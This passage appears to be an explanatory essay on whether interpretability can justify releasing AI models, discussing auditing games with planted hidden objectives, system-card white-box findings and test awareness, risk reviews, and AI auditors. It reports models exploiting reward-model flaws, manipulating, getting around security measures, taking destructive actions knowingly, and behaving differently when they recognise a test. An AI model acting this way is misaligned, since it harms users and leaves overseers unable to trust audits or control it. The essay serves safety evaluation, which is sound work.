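Honesty has no such rulebook. A first attempt might require a model's statements to depend on what it represents internally as true, not on what the user would like to hear. This rule needs exceptions, because a novelist may ask for a liar's dialogue and a historian may want a summary of a discredited theory. Developers then have to check how the model decides that an exception applies. That decision is a weak point, since training on Dolci, the public preference dataset, taught models to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. It is also hard to establish what a model represents as true. A direction that separates true sentences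 from false ones in an experiment might instead track what most people believe, and the difference would show only on questions that most people get wrong.

Circuits that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. One might detect that a user is upset, another might soften criticism, and a third might judge whether a business plan is sound. Together, they could lead the system to tell an upset user that a hopeless plan is promising. Twenty circuits form 190 pairs and can be active in more than a million different combinations.

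Long tasks are also harder to check. If an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of an agent's steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts every step of a 1,000-step task is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent may also write a note to a file and read it an hour later, so part of its process lies outside the network.

Finally, people may lack the concept a model uses. After studying AlphaZero's analysis, the four chess grandmasters still chose its move less than half the time. If an equally unfamiliar concept determined when a language model was candid, a person or another model would probably label it with the nearest familiar word, and the label would be wrong in cases where the concept differs from the word's usual meaning.

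### Whether stronger models are easier to read

Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes Olah's conjecture that readability falls as models become more capable, rises to a second peak at about human level, and then falls again.

Later results support parts of this curve. In OpenAI's experiments, widening a sparse model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Guide Labs' models became more readable by four measures as training compute increased. But the models in both cases are weak by current standards, so these results concern only the rising part of the curve. They also may not hold for ordinary models, because both groups built theirs to be readable.

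Other results suggest that more capable models may be harder to understand. Training sparse models on more text generally made their circuits larger, and Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". AISI also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so people can read less of what the models do, though this finding concerns written reasoning rather than concepts inside the network.

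AlphaZero is the closest we have to a test beyond human level. Its unfamiliar concepts were clear enough for another network to learn, and the grandmasters seemed to pick up some of them, which fits Olah's description of concepts that are crisp but alien. But "human level" is a poor guide to where interpretability would begin to fall, because a system can be far better than people at one task and useless at another. The studies also measure different things in different models, so they can't establish how interpretability changes with capability.

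Hubinger suggested that the fall in readability at the end might only reflect the limits of a human reader. If AI systems helped people read the internal computation, readability might level off or keep rising. Whether that works depends on how far people can trust those systems.

### Finding a planted objective

The most direct way to measure whether inspectors can find a bad process is to plant one. Olah's team at OpenAI did this with an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image classifier, for example to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

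*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a version of the game that Anthropic and outside collaborators played with a language model in 2025. They first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit. Its hidden objective was therefore a general one, to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

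Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that inspectors do better with more access. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams also had training data that described the flaws. The game used only one model, which did have a hidden objective. In an audit before release, nobody knows whether the model has a flaw, so developers need to know how often inspectors report a flaw in a model that has none.

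### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests of the new model, included a section of "white-box" analyses, which look inside the model. For one analysis, Anthropic monitored the model's activations across many transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a concept's activation reached the 99th percentile. These included episodes of strategic manipulation, getting around security measures, and breaking rules while concepts related to guilt were active. In one episode, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a concept labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated on words such as "dishonest".

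This kind of cut-off selects the most extreme transcripts whether or not anything is wrong with them, so it helps people decide what to read but doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. The guilt concept also needs careful interpretation, because it might influence what the model does next or only represent the meaning of the word "dishonest".

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Awareness also matters in the case of the agent that deleted another team's file from the build cache, because the right fix depends on it. If a model doesn't represent that a file is in use, developers can try to make it check. More checking won't help a model that represents this and deletes the file anyway,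 so developers have to change how much that information counts in its decision.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on November 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an analysis of the internals applies to both. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI judge scored the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice it made. The new model scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

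In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) gives these figures and objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is strong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and test awareness shapes its choices in 43%. From that result alone, the rate of misbehaviour without awareness could be anywhere from zero to 44%. It would be 44% if awareness prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, and it could be zero if awareness caused the misbehaviour because the model thought nothing real was at stake.

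An experiment can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects an audit by running the same audit with and without that awareness, as long as suppressing it doesn't disturb much else. Anthropic's researchers suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an experiment of this kind.

The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) raised a related concern about Anthropic's sabotage risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested may weaken the alignment assessment.

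### Low risk for the wrong reason

A system card collects test results, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence to judge the risk of catastrophic harm. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic gives four grounds for that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes most directly to the alignment assessment, so it supports only a small part of the overall argument.

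Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly as models grow. Test awareness might be more common than Anthropic thinks. Some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behavior led to the new rating, and the card's summary doesn't mention any discovery about their internal process as a reason.

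METR's staff reviewed the misalignment argument in October. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

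The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process. Any bias from this arrangement presumably favoured Anthropic, which makes the criticism more credible.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. An explanation of the model's process could in principle give a reason for trust that still holds as capability increases, but only if developers establish it again for each new model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low, but describes such step-by-step assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes".

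The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that talk of auditors "verifying" safety is premature when companies don't make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Claims about a model's process could at least take that form. For example, someone could test the claim that a model's choice to delete a file depends on whether the file is in use by changing only that fact and checking whether the choice changes.

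### Who reads the explanation

People can't read everything a large model computes, even if every item has a label. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens involves up to 160,000 concept activations. Reading all 160,000 would take a person more than 44 hours at one second each.

Reading a sample of runs saves time but misses rare failures. If a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 26% chance of seeing it cheat. AI systems can read all the runs, and developers already rely on them to do so. Anthropic's white-box audit uses an AI investigator and an AI judge, and the company's Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

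However, an AI reader can confabulate, producing a plausible account with no basis in the activations. *White-Box Interpretability* describes one of the techniques in the Mythos Preview card as liable to do this. Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if the technique's output included it consistently at different positions in the text. This guards against random errors, but not against a mistake the reader makes every time.

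A more serious worry is that the model doing the checking may share the fault it is meant to detect. Activation oracles, the question-answering models that Goodfire suggested for testing, usually start as a copy of the model they will examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, who planted quirks in models and tested how well oracles could identify them. The oracles did significantly worse without a safe base model to start from. The researchers tested a worst case, in which the quirks were fully expressed, and left open whether an oracle built from an early version of a model, before any quirk appears, could audit a later version.

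Developers can use an AI reader without trusting it. If it reports that a certain concept causes the model to delete files, they can suppress that concept and check whether the model still deletes files. They can test anything the reader reports this way, but not flaws it leaves out. To catch those, developers need to plant known flaws and see whether the reader reports them, use an independent reader built from a different model, and have people closely examine the most dangerous outputs.

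### A procedure for the decision

Any rule for deployment is provisional because the methods are not yet settled. The rule below turns the earlier list of needs and the tests of faithfulness into questions about a single release. It is for developers who want to cite an explanation of the model's process as a reason to release the model.

| Question | Answer that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
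| What must the model's choices depend on, and what must they not depend on? | Nobody can say precisely enough for an experiment to show a violation. |
| Does the explanation describe the version that users will get, with the same tools and permissions? | It describes an earlier version or a readable stand-in, and nobody has tested it on the real one. |
| Could the residual reverse a dangerous choice? | Yes, or nobody knows. |
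| Did the explanation predict the results of new experiments? | It missed by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, or the same method "explains" a nonsense task just as well. |
| Can the inspectors find planted flaws? | They miss the kinds that matter, or flag sound models about as often as flawed ones. |
| Does the model still behave well when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested? | It behaves worse, and developers haven't found and fixed the cause. |
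| If developers corrected a flaw, did a fresh inspection confirm the correction? | Only the tools they used to make the correction confirm it. |

To answer the question about the residual, developers need to compare actions, because an average coverage figure can hide the cases that matter. Suppose an agent's score for deleting a file is 2.0 points higher than its score for asking first. If the residual supplies 0.5 of that lead, the readable concepts favour deletion by 1.5 and explain the choice. If the residual supplies 2.5, the readable concepts favour asking by 0.5, and the agent deletes the file because of computation that nobody can read. Developers should calculate this for each kind of action that could do serious harm, including actions that the agent narrowly rejected.

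Audits need more planted flaws than any audit described here has used. Inspectors who miss 10% of flaws still have about a 4% chance of finding all of 30 planted ones, so finding all 30 is evidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Similar evidence for a miss rate below 1% requires finding all of about 300. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, since nobody chose them to be findable.

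Developers may still have enough reason to release a model they can't explain if it is too weak to do serious harm, or if it can act only inside a system that blocks dangerous actions. They should then base their argument for release on those reasons instead of on an explanation, and review the decision when the model gains new abilities or permissions. If an inspection finds a dangerous process, those reasons have to be strong enough to justify releasing a model known to be flawed.

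The bracket model fails this check because the number of closing brackets depends on the length of the list, which the goal rules out. Developers should retrain the model or let it close only lists of lengths it handles correctly. They could also use an ordinary program that counts brackets instead.

Test awareness is already a problem in auditing Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has published how often its tools connect the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it makes, but according to cheema, it has given little or no estimate of how much that awareness affects the choice. Until it does, good behaviour in the audit is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the consequences are real.
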